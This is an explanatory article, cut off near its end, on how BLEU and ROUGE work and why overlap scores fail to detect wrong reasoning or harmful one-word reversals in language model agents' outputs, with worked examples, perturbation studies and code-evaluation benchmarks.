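# Do BLEU and ROUGE measure whether a language model agent reasons and acts correctly?

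## How BLEU and ROUGE work, and what counts as a correct agent step

BLEU and ROUGE measure how much wording a text shares with a reference text. BLEU (Bilingual Evaluation Understudy) came out of machine translation research in 2002. ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) came out of research on automatic summaries and took its standard form in 2004. Both take little computation and need no human once the reference texts exist. Evaluators now also apply them to language model agents. These are programs in which a language model works through a task step by step, writes down its reasoning, calls tools such as a database or a web browser, and ends with an answer or an action.

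Such scores are hard to apply to agents because a wrong step can look much like a right one. A transfer to the wrong bank account, for example, may differ from the intended transfer by a single digit. A right step can also look unlike the evaluator's reference example, because most goals can be reached in several ways. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025), in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems*, add that errors can compound with each step an agent takes. An evaluator who relies on overlap to judge reasoning or action may therefore pass an agent that fails at its task or reject one that succeeds.

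### BLEU

The *candidate* is the agent's text or action that the evaluator wants to score. The *reference* is a text or action that the evaluator treats as correct. An *n-gram* is a sequence of n consecutive tokens, which can be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. If each word is one token, "open the red folder" contains four 1-grams, three 2-grams, two 3-grams and one 4-gram.

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in a reference. Taken plainly, that share is easy to inflate: a candidate that repeats "the" five times would reach 100% on single words against any reference containing "the". BLEU therefore clips the counts. An n-gram earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in any one reference:

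$$p_n = \frac{\sum_{g} \min\left(\text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g),\ \max_{j}\,\text{count}_{\text{ref}_j}(g)\right)}{\sum_{g} \text{count}_{\text{cand}}(g)}$$

Here $g$ runs over the distinct n-grams of length $n$ in the candidate and $j$ over the references. For a whole test set, BLEU takes the sums over all candidates before dividing, so the BLEU of a test set is not the average BLEU of its sentences.

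Evaluators normally compute $p_n$ for n = 1 to 4 and take the geometric mean. A brevity penalty, $BP$, then lowers the score of candidates that reach high precision by being short:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \cdot \exp\left(\frac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\right), \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The candidate has length $c$ and the reference has length $r$. If there are several references, $r is the length closest to the candidate's. A 10-word candidate compared with a 15-word reference keeps about 61% ($e^{-0.5}$) of its score. The result lies between 0 and 1, though many papers multiply it by 100.

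Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, compare a clumsy 18-token machine translation of a news sentence about a man boarding a plane to Miami with four references. Fifteen tokens match. "When" and "taken" occur in no reference, and clipping excludes the second of the two commas because no reference has more than one. The four precisions are 15/18, 10/17, 5/16 and 3/15, with a geometric mean of 0.42. One reference is also 18 tokens long, so the brevity penalty is 1 and the BLEU score is 0.42.

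A single short candidate often shares no 4-gram with its reference, which makes $p_4$ and the geometric mean zero, however well the individual words match. Smoothing replaces the zero with a small positive value. In the default setting of SacreBLEU, a widely used implementation, the first n-gram length without a match is counted as half a match, the next as a quarter, and so on. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) credits SacreBLEU with easing one of the main complaints about BLEU, that papers computed and reported it inconsistently. The settings matter more for agents than for translations, since a three-word command has no 4-grams.

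The formula lets a candidate vary a great deal without lowering its score. Word order affects the score only through the longer n-grams, so the chunks between mismatches can be rearranged freely. The Miami sentence has eight such chunks, which gives 8! = 40,320 orderings that score at least as well, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken". The formula also weights all n-grams equally, whether or not they carry the content. A word that matches nothing lowers the score by the same amount whatever it is. Callison-Burch and colleagues note that replacing "when" and "taken" with "black" and "helicopters" would not have changed the score. In an agent's output, a harmless synonym and a wrong account number can lower the score by the same amount.

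Extra references widen the range of wordings that earn credit, but only if they differ from one another. Near-duplicate references cover hardly more wordings than one does, so Rudd and colleagues recommend several diverse ones. However, n-grams from diverse references can combine into a sentence that none of them supports, such as one containing both "carry" and "take" where the source had a single verb.

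### ROUGE

BLEU measures how much of the candidate occurs in the reference. ROUGE in its original form measures the reverse, how much of the reference the candidate covers, which suits summaries because a short text can easily leave out something important. ROUGE-N does this with n-grams:

$$R = \frac{\text{shared n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the reference}}, \qquad P = \frac{\text{shared n-grams}}{\text{n-grams in the candidate}}, \qquad F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{R + \beta^2 P}$$

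The F-measure $F$ combines recall $R$ and precision $P$. A larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. With $\beta = 1$, the usual choice today, $F$ is the harmonic mean of $R$ and $P$. ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of consecutive words.

ROUGE-L counts the words in the longest sequence that both texts contain in the same order, instead of counting shared n-grams. The words need not be adjacent, so "open the folder and read the file" and "open the file" have a longest common sequence of three words. Recall is this length divided by the length of the reference, and precision is this length divided by the length of the candidate. With several references, the evaluator usually keeps the highest score. If a paper reports only a "ROUGE score", the score could be from any of these variants, which differ widely in how well they agree with human ratings of summaries.

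One example from Rudd and colleagues is short enough to score by hand. The prompt asks for the purpose and outcomes of the Apollo 11 mission, and the reference answer has 54 words. One candidate answer wrongly places the landing on Mars, but 29 of its 34 words appear in the reference in the same order. Its ROUGE-L precision is 29/34 = 0.85, its recall is 29/54 = 0.54, and its F-measure is 0.66. A correct paraphrase, which uses "moon rocks" instead of "lunar samples", shares only 16 of its 45 words with the reference in the same order, so its F-measure is 0.32.

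A third candidate states in 13 words that the mission landed Armstrong and Aldrin on the Moon. Ten of those words match the 54-word reference in order, which gives good precision (0.77) but a recall of only 0.19. This is contrary to Rudd and colleagues' expectation that the candidate might score reasonably well on a recall-oriented metric such as ROUGE-L. BLEU would also score it low, because the brevity penalty would multiply its score by about 0.04.

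### Original purpose, and the decline of BLEU in translation

Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM designed BLEU as a fast substitute for human evaluation of translations, which was too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a system. They tested it on five sets of Chinese-to-English translations, some by machines and some by people. BLEU ranked the sets much as human judges did and separated the human translations from the machine ones. Chin-Yew Lin, who built ROUGE, compared its scores with human judgments of summaries from the Document Understanding Conferences, a series of US government-run evaluations. Both studies tested whether average scores over many texts rise and fall with average human ratings. They did not show whether either metric can identify a single bad sentence in a good system's output.

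Confidence in BLEU fell even within machine translation. Callison-Burch and colleagues re-examined a 2005 evaluation by NIST, the US standards institute, in which the Arabic-to-English entry that human judges placed first came sixth by BLEU. Across all seven entries, BLEU accounted for 14% of the variation (R² = 0.14) in ratings of adequacy, meaning how much of the reference's meaning a translation conveys. Without that one entry, it accounted for 87%. People had helped to produce that entry by choosing and editing machine suggestions, while the other six came from statistical systems of a single type. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU could track changes to one system or compare similar ones, but should not decide between systems that work in very different ways. Translation researchers largely kept reporting it as their main score. In 2021, Tom Kocmi and colleagues wrote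 "Do not use BLEU", which *What do the metrics mean?* (2026) quotes. A year later, the metrics report of WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, had "Stop Using BLEU" in its subtitle. That report, *Results of WMT22 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Rei and colleagues, 2022), ranked BLEU 19th of 20 metrics, and last of the 13 that use a reference. On 564 pairs of translation systems that bilingual raters had judged, BLEU scores matched the raters' choice of the better system 70.7% of the time, compared with 86.2% for the best metric, a large neural network trained on human ratings. BLEU is still widely used, as *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) notes.

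The 2022 results also give a reason for caution about human ratings. For six languages, mostly non-expert crowd workers had rated translations into English by comparing them with a reference. Against those ratings, the ranking of the metrics nearly reversed. A variant of BLEU came first at 66.9%, BLEU itself came fourth at 65.3%, and the neural network that had led the other comparison fell to 11th at 62.0%. Freitag and colleagues suspect that the workers quickly matched surface wording instead of reading for meaning. If so, overlap scores did well because the workers took the same shortcut as the metrics, and this could also happen when a person grades an agent while looking at the reference.

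### Four meanings of "correct"

An evaluator who calls an agent's output correct may mean several things, and an output can be correct in one sense but not in another. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel a hotel booking if cancellation is still free. The agent reasons about the deadline, sends a request to the hotel's system and reports back.

- The final answer is true. The agent reports that the booking is gone and the user owes nothing, and this is so.
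- Each reasoning step follows from the evidence and from the steps before it. If the deadline is 12 May and the agent misreads it as 20 May, it will still conclude on 10 May that cancellation is free. The conclusion is true and the reasoning is faulty.
- The action has the required effect. After the request, the hotel's system no longer holds this booking and still holds the user's others. Programmers call this functional correctness, and for code they usually check it with unit tests, which run a program on inputs with known results.
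- A person prefers the output. A user may like a warm, detailed confirmation better than a curt one, including when the warm one is false.

Papineni and Lin validated their scores against human judgments of quality. Such judgments are closest to preference, although ratings of adequacy or coverage also take meaning into account. This validation gives no direct reason to trust the scores on whether an inference is valid or whether a booking has been removed from a database. For code, Rudd and colleagues say that a metric like BLEU may serve as a rough first measure of syntax and structure but cannot assess functionality or logic.

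### Comparing a score with a standard

BLEU and ROUGE produce scores, so an evaluator who wants a verdict has to choose a cut-off. A *false acceptance* is a wrong candidate that scores high, typically because it differs from the reference in only a few decisive words, like the answer that placed Apollo 11 on Mars. A *false rejection* is a correct candidate that scores low, typically because it is worded differently, like the paraphrase about moon rocks. Any cut-off between 0.32 and 0.66 produces both errors, and no cut-off lets the evaluator accept the paraphrase and reject the Mars answer.

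Researchers often use *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to judge a score without fixing a cut-off. It equals the chance that the score ranks a random correct item above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. If two correct answers score 0.6 and 0.3 and two wrong ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

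*System-level agreement* means that a score ranks whole systems as humans do. For example, agent A has a higher average BLEU than agent B, and human raters also prefer A. *Instance-level agreement* means that the score matches human judgment of a single output, such as one cancelled booking. Errors on single outputs can cancel out in an average, so a score may do well on systems and badly on instances. The 2005 evaluation includes an example of an error on a single output. Two translations of a sentence about an Iranian minister's boycott of a conference had similar n-gram matches (27 single words and ten 4-grams for one, 24 and 12 for the other), yet the judges gave the first 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy and the second 5 and 4. The first translation lost the boycott, which the second expressed as "will not attend". *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*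 (Lavie, 2025) reports a gap between the two levels for other kinds of metric too. Large language models did well at ranking systems, but reference-based baseline metrics beat them on single segments.

An *LLM judge* is a language model used to decide whether a candidate is correct. For instance, an evaluator may show it the question, the reference and the candidate, and ask for a yes or no. Such a judge can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. One weakness, noted in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025), is that developers may already have used the same kind of judge to optimise the systems under test. For that ranking, the organisers combined LLM judges with trained metrics and gave later human assessments precedence over the result.

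Scores based on overlap with a reference can agree with human grades on single outputs, even in a reasoning task. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, includes 45 solutions that human reviewers graded blind. BLEU had a Pearson correlation of 0.70 with those grades and ROUGE had one of 0.68, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. A similarity score based on sentence embeddings, which are numerical representations of meaning, reached only 0.32. Part of the agreement arises because the reviewers used a rubric based on the reference solution. Length also explains part of it, but controlling for length weakened the correlation without removing it. The benchmark's LLM judge gave high-overlap solutions less credit than the human reviewers did.

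## One agent instruction scored by hand: paraphrase, a one-word reversal and near-duplicate references

Suppose an agent that manages a company's servers must write an instruction for a clean-up tool. The evaluator's reference is "delete the backup files older than thirty days and keep the rest". One agent writes the same sentence with "newer" in place of "older", so the tool would delete the recent backups and keep the old ones. Another agent writes "remove any backup file whose age exceeds 30 days but leave everything else", which means the same as the reference. The calculations below ignore case and punctuation and use no smoothing or stemming (cutting words to a common stem, so that "files" matches "file").

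The wrong candidate, with "newer", matches the reference on 11 of its 12 words. Because the wrong word is in the middle of the sentence, two of the eleven 2-grams, three of the ten 3-grams and four of the nine 4-grams don't match either. The precisions are therefore 11/12, 9/11, 7/10 and 5/9. Their product is 35/120, whose fourth root is 0.735. The candidate and reference are the same length, so there is no brevity penalty and BLEU is 0.735. ROUGE-L is 11/12, or 0.917.

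The correct candidate shares only "backup" and "days" with the reference. None of its 2-grams match, so its BLEU score is 0. Its ROUGE-L precision is 2/13 and its recall is 2/12, which gives an F-measure of 0.16. Any cut-off low enough to accept this instruction also accepts the one that destroys the recent backups.

Replacing "files" with "copies" is harmless, but it lowers the scores exactly as much as replacing "older" with "newer". An agent could also swap the two verbs and write "keep the backup files older than thirty days and delete the rest". All 12 words match, so ROUGE-1 is a perfect 1, and BLEU is 0.742, slightly higher than for "newer".

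### Adding a reference and replacing one

Adding a near-duplicate second reference, with "retain" in place of "keep", changes no score, because "retain" occurs in neither candidate. With a differently worded second reference, "remove any backup whose age exceeds 30 days and leave everything else", the correct candidate's precisions are 11/13, 8/12, 5/11 and 2/10, which raises its BLEU to 0.476. Its ROUGE-L rises to 0.88. Both scores are still lower than the wrong candidate's.

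| References | Wrong candidate: BLEU | Wrong candidate: ROUGE-L | Correct candidate: BLEU | Correct candidate: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.735 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Original and near-duplicate | 0.735 | 0.917 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Original and differently worded | 0.735 | 0.917 | 0.476 | 0.88 |
| Differently worded only | 0 | 0.25 | 0.476 | 0.88 |

The wrong candidate keeps its score because BLEU clips each n-gram's count at its maximum in any one reference. A new reference can raise that maximum or leave it unchanged, so it cannot lower a precision. Extra references can therefore correct false rejections but not false acceptances, except that a new reference can slightly lower a score through the brevity penalty. A 13-word candidate has no penalty with a 10-word reference, but adding a 14-word reference, which is closer in length, lowers its score by about 7%.

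For ROUGE, the same argument holds only if the evaluator keeps the best score over all references. The implementation that *References Matter* (2025) uses can also average the scores. Averaging over the two differently worded references would lower the wrong candidate's ROUGE-L to 0.58, but the correct candidate would still score lower, at 0.52. Averaging can also make extra references look harmful. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (2026) found that scores fell as the number of references grew on two dialogue datasets with varied references, and attributed this to the difficulty of scoring well against all of them at once. On a third dataset, where the references closely resemble one another, their number hardly mattered.

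In principle, the evaluator could keep adding references until every correct wording scores above 0.735. That would take many references, because a sentence with five places that each allow three wordings has 243 versions.

If we drop the original reference and score only against the differently worded one, the wrong candidate falls to a BLEU of 0 and the candidates are ranked correctly, but a wrong instruction worded like the remaining reference still scores high. An agent that writes "remove any backup whose age exceeds 3 days and leave everything else" gets a BLEU of 0.735 and a ROUGE of 0.917, and the tool deletes backups that are four days old.

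### One wrong word in a longer text

Length makes false acceptance worse. Take a candidate and a reference of $L$ words each that differ in a single word, at least three words from either end. If the n-grams containing the wrong word match nothing elsewhere in the reference, then

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{L-1}{L}\cdot\frac{L-3}{L-1}\cdot\frac{L-5}{L-2}\cdot\frac{L-7}{L-3}\right)^{1/4} = \left(\frac{(L-5)(L-7)}{L(L-2)}\right)^{1/4}$$

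and ROUGE-L is $1 - 1/L$. For 12 words BLEU is 0.735, as above. It is 0.948 for 50 words, 0.974 for 100 and 0.987 for 200. For long texts the loss is roughly $2.5/L$, since one wrong word breaks n of the n-grams of each length and the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. A paraphrase gets no such relief, because its mismatches multiply as the text grows. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) describes the same weakness in summaries, where high overlap elsewhere can drown out a small factual change.

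Even several errors may not lower the score much. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust the Judges?*, used a language model to corrupt correct answers in four steps of increasing severity. The paper's printed example is a 76-word answer about American independence. In the most corrupted version, the Fourth of July is an unofficial event, the date is 5 August 1781, and the colonies gain independence from Spain. Its ROUGE-L against the uncorrupted answer, calculated by hand as above, is still 0.80.

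### Perturbation tests

Researchers test metrics on a larger scale by damaging good texts in known ways and checking whether the score falls. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) does this with about 31,000 pairs, each containing an English machine translation of a sentence and a copy with one change. The original sentences come from ten languages, and the changes are of 35 kinds. A metric passes on a pair if it scores the intact translation strictly higher than the damaged one, with a human translation as the reference.

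BLEU passed on 78.7% of pairs and ROUGE-2 on 66.6%. On the errors that the study classes as critical, such as antonyms, negations, wrong numbers and missing subjects, BLEU passed on 80.3% and ROUGE-2 on 76.9%. So BLEU failed on about one critical error in five, even with the intact version to compare against. This is probably because BLEU falls only if the change breaks an n-gram that matched the reference. A machine translation often already differs from the reference at that spot, and then the change replaces one unmatched word with another and the score doesn't fall.

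This test is lenient because a drop of any size counts as a pass. The backup example would pass too, since the intact instruction scores 1 and the reversed one scores 0.735. An evaluator needs to know whether the drop is large compared with the drop caused by harmless rewording.

Baral (2026), in *LexFlip*, measured the size of the drop. The test set has 373 sentences from Quebec statutes in French, each with one edit that changes its legal force, such as *peut* (may) for *doit* (must). For each metric $m$, Baral compares the score of a sentence $s$ paired with itself, with its edited version $s'$, and with an unrelated sentence $u$:

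$$\text{margin} = \frac{m(s,s) - m(s,s')}{m(s,s) - m(s,u)}$$

A margin of 1 means the reversed law scores as low as an unrelated sentence, and a margin of 0 means the reversal does not change the score. Token Jaccard, which divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number of distinct words in the two combined, had a margin of only 0.079. Yet it ranked the identical pair above the edited one 99.2% of the time, so reporting only the ranking would have made it look nearly perfect. Baral did not run harmless paraphrases as a control, which is a gap in the design.

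The size of a drop in score also has little to do with how much the changed word matters. *Curious Case of Language Generation Evaluation Metrics* (2020) found that removing every "a" from a set of texts cut BLEU by 53.8%, while replacing "people" throughout lowered it by less than 0.4 points, because "a" is much more frequent. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) found that average BLEU scores were only slightly lower for translation errors that reverse a text's sentiment than for errors that do not.

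Human ratings of damaged texts allow a more direct comparison. In *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021) wrote 34 templates for damaging texts in six tasks, including translation, summarization and dialogue. One template changes names, so that "Cameron is the director of Titanic" becomes "Kate is the director of Titanic". They collected human scores for the damaged texts and compared them with the scores of 25 metrics, which disagreed with the human scores for several kinds of damage. *RoMe* (2022) reports correlations of 0.01 to 0.06, depending on the perturbation, between BLEU and human ratings of semantic similarity on perturbed texts. For summaries, *GO FIGURE* (2020) injected factual errors into reference texts and found that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L did not reliably measure them. Gharsallah and colleagues recount that ROUGE sometimes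 gave the more corrupted summary the higher score.

Limited evidence suggests that the backup example is a fair test of overlap scores. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited agent systems that check whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. Naturally written reversals had a token Jaccard of about 0.72 with the original, and faithful full rewrites had one of about 0.06. In the backup example, the reversal scores 0.83 and the paraphrase 0.09. Frias's explanation is that writers negate a sentence by inserting or swapping a word, but restate it by replacing most of the words. The study had only ten pairs for each condition, all from a single project, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere.

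### References written to differ

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, asked linguists to paraphrase the German reference translations of a 2019 test set as much as possible. They then compared BLEU's ranking of 22 translation systems with the ranking by human raters, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Replacing the standard references with the paraphrased ones raised τ from 0.72 to 0.79 on the 2019 test set and from 0.75 to 0.91 on the 2018 test set.

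The paraphrases had to differ a great deal. In a pilot with looser instructions, the linguists made only minor changes, which hardly affected the scores. Adding a second ordinary translation to the first gave a τ of 0.75, as did using all four references together. Both were worse than the single paraphrased reference.

Under the clipping rule, adding a paraphrased reference to the standard one changes little, because most n-grams that match the paraphrase also match the standard reference. Using the paraphrase alone removes the easy matches. Against the standard reference, the most frequent matching 4-gram in the best system's output was the German for "he said" with its punctuation, which matched 28 times. Against the paraphrases, the most frequent matches carried content, such as "Wheeling, West Virginia" and the magnitude of an earthquake. BLEU scores also fell by about two thirds (from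 43.6 to 15.1 for the best system), so an evaluator who switches to paraphrased references needs a new cut-off.

These findings concern rankings of whole systems. Freitag and colleagues did not test whether using a paraphrased reference helps detect a single sentence whose meaning has been reversed, and the "3 days" candidate shows how such a sentence can go undetected.

Because hiring linguists is expensive, other researchers have generated the extra references automatically. Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, used language models to rewrite one reference into many and reported significantly better correlation with human ratings. *Towards Multiple References Era* (2023) adds a filter that selects for diversity, and also reports a large improvement on the WMT22 metrics data. However, Bawden, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference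 Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing*, found that more diverse paraphrases help BLEU more, but that the gains are small even when people write the paraphrases. These results may be compatible, since Bawden and colleagues studied only BLEU and the later work also covers other metrics.

Bawden and colleagues also found that the paraphrases' accuracy seemed to matter less than their diversity. One automatic method beat human paraphrases on sentence-level BLEU. Inaccurate paraphrases may be tolerable when errors average out over a test set of translations, but they would be dangerous for agent instructions. If a paraphrasing model turned "older than thirty days" into "up to thirty days old", an agent that made the same mistake would get full credit.

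### Stemming, smoothing, synonyms and embeddings

A defender of overlap scores could object that the backup example uses their crudest form. The example is easy to recompute with the usual refinements and only the original reference.

- Stemming lets "file" match "files". The correct candidate's ROUGE-L rises from 0.16 to 0.24. Its BLEU stays at 0, since it still has no matching 3-gram.
- Smoothing, in SacreBLEU's default form, lifts its BLEU from 0 to 0.037, or to 0.068 together with stemming.
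- A synonym list that pairs "delete" with "remove", "keep" with "leave" and "thirty" with "30" brings its ROUGE-L to 0.48, if the evaluator also uses stemming.

These refinements leave the wrong candidate's scores at 0.735 and 0.917. They give credit for more wordings, so like extra references they can reduce only false rejections. For short texts, the score also depends heavily on the smoothing variant. *On the Evaluation of Commit Message Generation Models* (2021) gives the example of "fix merge conflicts", which means the same as its reference but scores 0, 25 or 100 in three versions of BLEU. METEOR, an older metric that takes synonyms into account, passed on 73.6% of the pairs of Karpinska and colleagues, fewer than BLEU. On critical errors alone, it did slightly better than BLEU (83.0% against 80.3%).

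Embeddings are a more serious candidate, because they can detect that "exceeds 30 days" and "older than thirty days" are close in meaning. BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings in context, passed on 98.1% of the same pairs, but its score often drops very little. Karpinska and colleagues express each drop as a share of the drop for an empty translation. On that scale, a wrong number lowers the score by 0.044, while putting the sentence in lower case lowers it by 0.33. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) found that BERTScore often does not penalise swapped numbers, dates or pronouns at all. In four printed examples, the score rose by between 0.17% and 0.52%.

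Seven embedding metrics, including versions of BERTScore, did worse than plain token overlap on Baral's legal reversals. Their margins were between 0.022 and 0.039, compared with 0.079 for token Jaccard. "Older" and "newer" occur in much the same contexts, so embeddings tend to place them close together.

The same problem appears in deployed agent software. Frias tested a guard that compares a rewritten instruction with the original by embedding similarity and raises an alarm if the score is below 0.60. It raised no alarm on any of 56 changes that broke the meaning, or on 15 faithful rewrites. For example, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" in an instruction about participants with chest tightness scored 0.9608. No threshold for that guard gave more than 58% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on good and on bad items), where guessing gives 50%.

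Embeddings still contain some information about reversal. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that had equally high word overlap, the two strongest embedding models reached an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.90. In ordinary use, however, reversals have high overlap and faithful rewrites have low overlap. Frias tried to correct for this with a rule that combines embedding similarity and word overlap, fitted on one set of texts and tested on two others. Its balanced accuracy was 75.0% on one test set but only 53.3% on the other, which came from a separate writing session.

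Models trained for the purpose do better, with some caveats. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) fine-tuned a learned metric on negated sentences and made it clearly more sensitive to negations and antonyms. Entailment models, which estimate whether one sentence follows from another, had the highest margin in Baral's test, 0.670 when applied in both directions. Baral points out that such models are trained on many negations and antonyms and may simply have learned the pattern. In Frias's study, an entailment model's AUROC fell from 0.831 to 0.533 on the separately written data.

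In Baral's test, an LLM judge using a rubric that deducted one point for each legal error had a margin of 0.370. The wording of the prompt mattered a lot. In a direct comparison, a plain instruction without the list of error types raised the margin from 0.421 to 0.687. Gharsallah and colleagues got better results with pipelines that break an answer into single claims and check each one. On their graded corruptions, these pipelines ordered the versions almost perfectly (Kendall's τ between −0.94 and −0.96, where −1 is ideal), while six LLM judges that scored the whole answer at once reached between −0.70 and −0.86. Those judges were fairly small open models, so a current frontier model might do as well as the pipelines.

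### Near-duplicates between training and test data

Near-duplicates between the training data and the test set cause a different problem from near-duplicate references for the same item. If a model trained on an item nearly identical to a test item, it can get a high overlap score by repeating the old answer.

Commit messages are the short notes in which programmers describe changes to their code. A neural translation model that generated these messages from code changes had scored 31.92 out of 100 on BLEU. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Neural-machine-translation-based commit message generation*, read 200 of its messages and judged 71 to be good. For 70 of those 71, they found a nearly identical message in the training data, attached to a similar code change. About 16% of the dataset consisted of messages that a bot had written or that contained almost no information, such as "update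 changelog". When Liu and colleagues removed these from the training and test data and retrained the model, its BLEU score fell to 14.19. Part of that fall reflects a harder test set.

They then built a program that finds the most similar code change in the training data and copies its message word for word. It scored 38.55 on the original data and 16.42 on the cleaned data, beating the neural model both times. Human raters compared 200 messages from each system on the cleaned data and also slightly preferred the copied ones (1.46 against 1.34 on a scale from 0 to 4). So BLEU ranked the two systems correctly. But the neural model's score of 31.92 on the original data was poor evidence that it understood any code, since a program with no such understanding scored higher.

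Later models had a similar weakness. *Revisiting Learning-based Commit Message Generation* (Dong, Lou and colleagues, 2023) examined five systems and found that around 90% of their messages followed a few simple patterns, such as "Add ... to ..." or "Remove unused ...", compared with about half of the messages by human programmers. The systems remained competitive on BLEU and similar metrics even when their input contained only the marks for added, removed and unchanged lines, without the code itself.

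The effect can also appear in a language model's individual answers. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) gives three examples from a model fine-tuned on question answering. The model's answer had a BLEU score of 0.499 for an item with near-duplicates in the training data, 0.086 for an item that occurred once, and 0.062 for an item that did not occur. These scores are only an illustration, since there is one example of each kind.

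Duplicates can also affect learned metrics, which might replace BLEU and ROUGE. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) found that the released training files of one such metric contained 50.2% of the samples in a test set on which its developers reported results. The study did not retrain that metric and does not claim that the metric's scores are inflated. For another metric design, it found that leaving the duplicates in the training data raised results by 1.7 and 2.5 points on two test sets.

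To remove training items that overlap with the test set, developers usually compare strings, which misses paraphrases just as BLEU does. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates. They also fine-tuned three models on data in which 4 items in 10,000 were reworded duplicates from a reasoning benchmark, about the rate they estimate for real training data. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points even on benchmark questions that had no duplicate in the training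 data.

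## Programs and database queries checked by running them

Code is useful for testing overlap scores because an evaluator can run a program and see whether it works. Researchers have compared BLEU with functional correctness on the same programs since 2021, and a similar comparison was made in 2026 for an agent that writes database queries.

### Unit tests and pass@k

The usual way of scoring generated code comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), which introduced OpenAI's early code-writing model Codex and HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, and the model has to write the rest. Each problem also has a reference solution and an average of 7.7 unit tests. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand because the training data included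 much of GitHub, which already contains solutions to many published programming problems. They ran the model's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where faulty or malicious code can do no damage.

One of the easier problems is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list `l`. A unit test might call the function with [1, 2, 3] and check that it returns [2, 3, 4]. Both `return [i + 1 for i in l]` and `return list(map(lambda x: x + 1, l))` pass, while `return [i - 1 for i in l]` returns [0, 1, 2] and fails. If the first program is the reference and every word, number and symbol counts as a token, the failing program has a BLEU score of 0.66. The `map` version scores 0 because it shares no 3-gram with the reference.

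A language model can write a different program each time it attempts a problem, so one attempt per problem gives a noisy result. Chen and colleagues therefore report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes all the tests. They generate a larger number n of programs for each problem, count the number c that pass, and compute

$$\text{pass@}k = \underset{\text{problems}}{\text{mean}}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

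The fraction is the share of possible selections of k programs that contain only failures. If 2 out of 5 programs pass, pass@1 is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For pass@3, only one of the ten possible selections contains only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − 0.4)³ gives 0.78, which is too low. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt and 70.2% with 100.

A high pass@100 is useful only to someone who can pick out the program that works. When Chen and colleagues used the tests to choose from 100 programs for each problem, a version of Codex with extra training solved 77.5% of the problems. It solved 44.5% when they instead chose the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token. Pass@1 better describes an agent that acts once, without tests to choose between its attempts.

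### BLEU against tests and programmers' grades

Chen and colleagues also computed the BLEU score of every program that their largest Codex model wrote for HumanEval. For each problem, they compared the scores of programs that passed and programs that failed. The two distributions overlapped a great deal, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones. This shows that BLEU is unreliable here, but not by how much, because the paper plots only four randomly chosen problems and gives no overall percentage.

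*VerilogEval* (Liu, Pinckney and colleagues, 2023) repeated the check for Verilog, a language engineers use to describe digital circuits. For each of the benchmark's 156 problems, a simulator feeds the same input signals to the generated circuit and the reference circuit and compares their outputs. On the two problems that the paper plots, BLEU again did not clearly separate correct from wrong solutions.

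*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev, Sokolov and colleagues, 2022) used another possible standard, programmers' opinions, on two Python datasets. CoNaLa contains questions from the programming site Stack Overflow, most of which need only one line of code. In Hearthstone, the model has to turn descriptions of cards from a computer game into longer code with a rigid structure. Programmers graded each output from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem).

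The five real systems for CoNaLa and two for Hearthstone gave too few pairs to compare. Evtikhiev and colleagues therefore built synthetic systems by replacing up to 30% of a real system's outputs with ones the programmers had graded higher or lower. For every pair of systems, they checked whether the metric and the programmers agreed on which was better.

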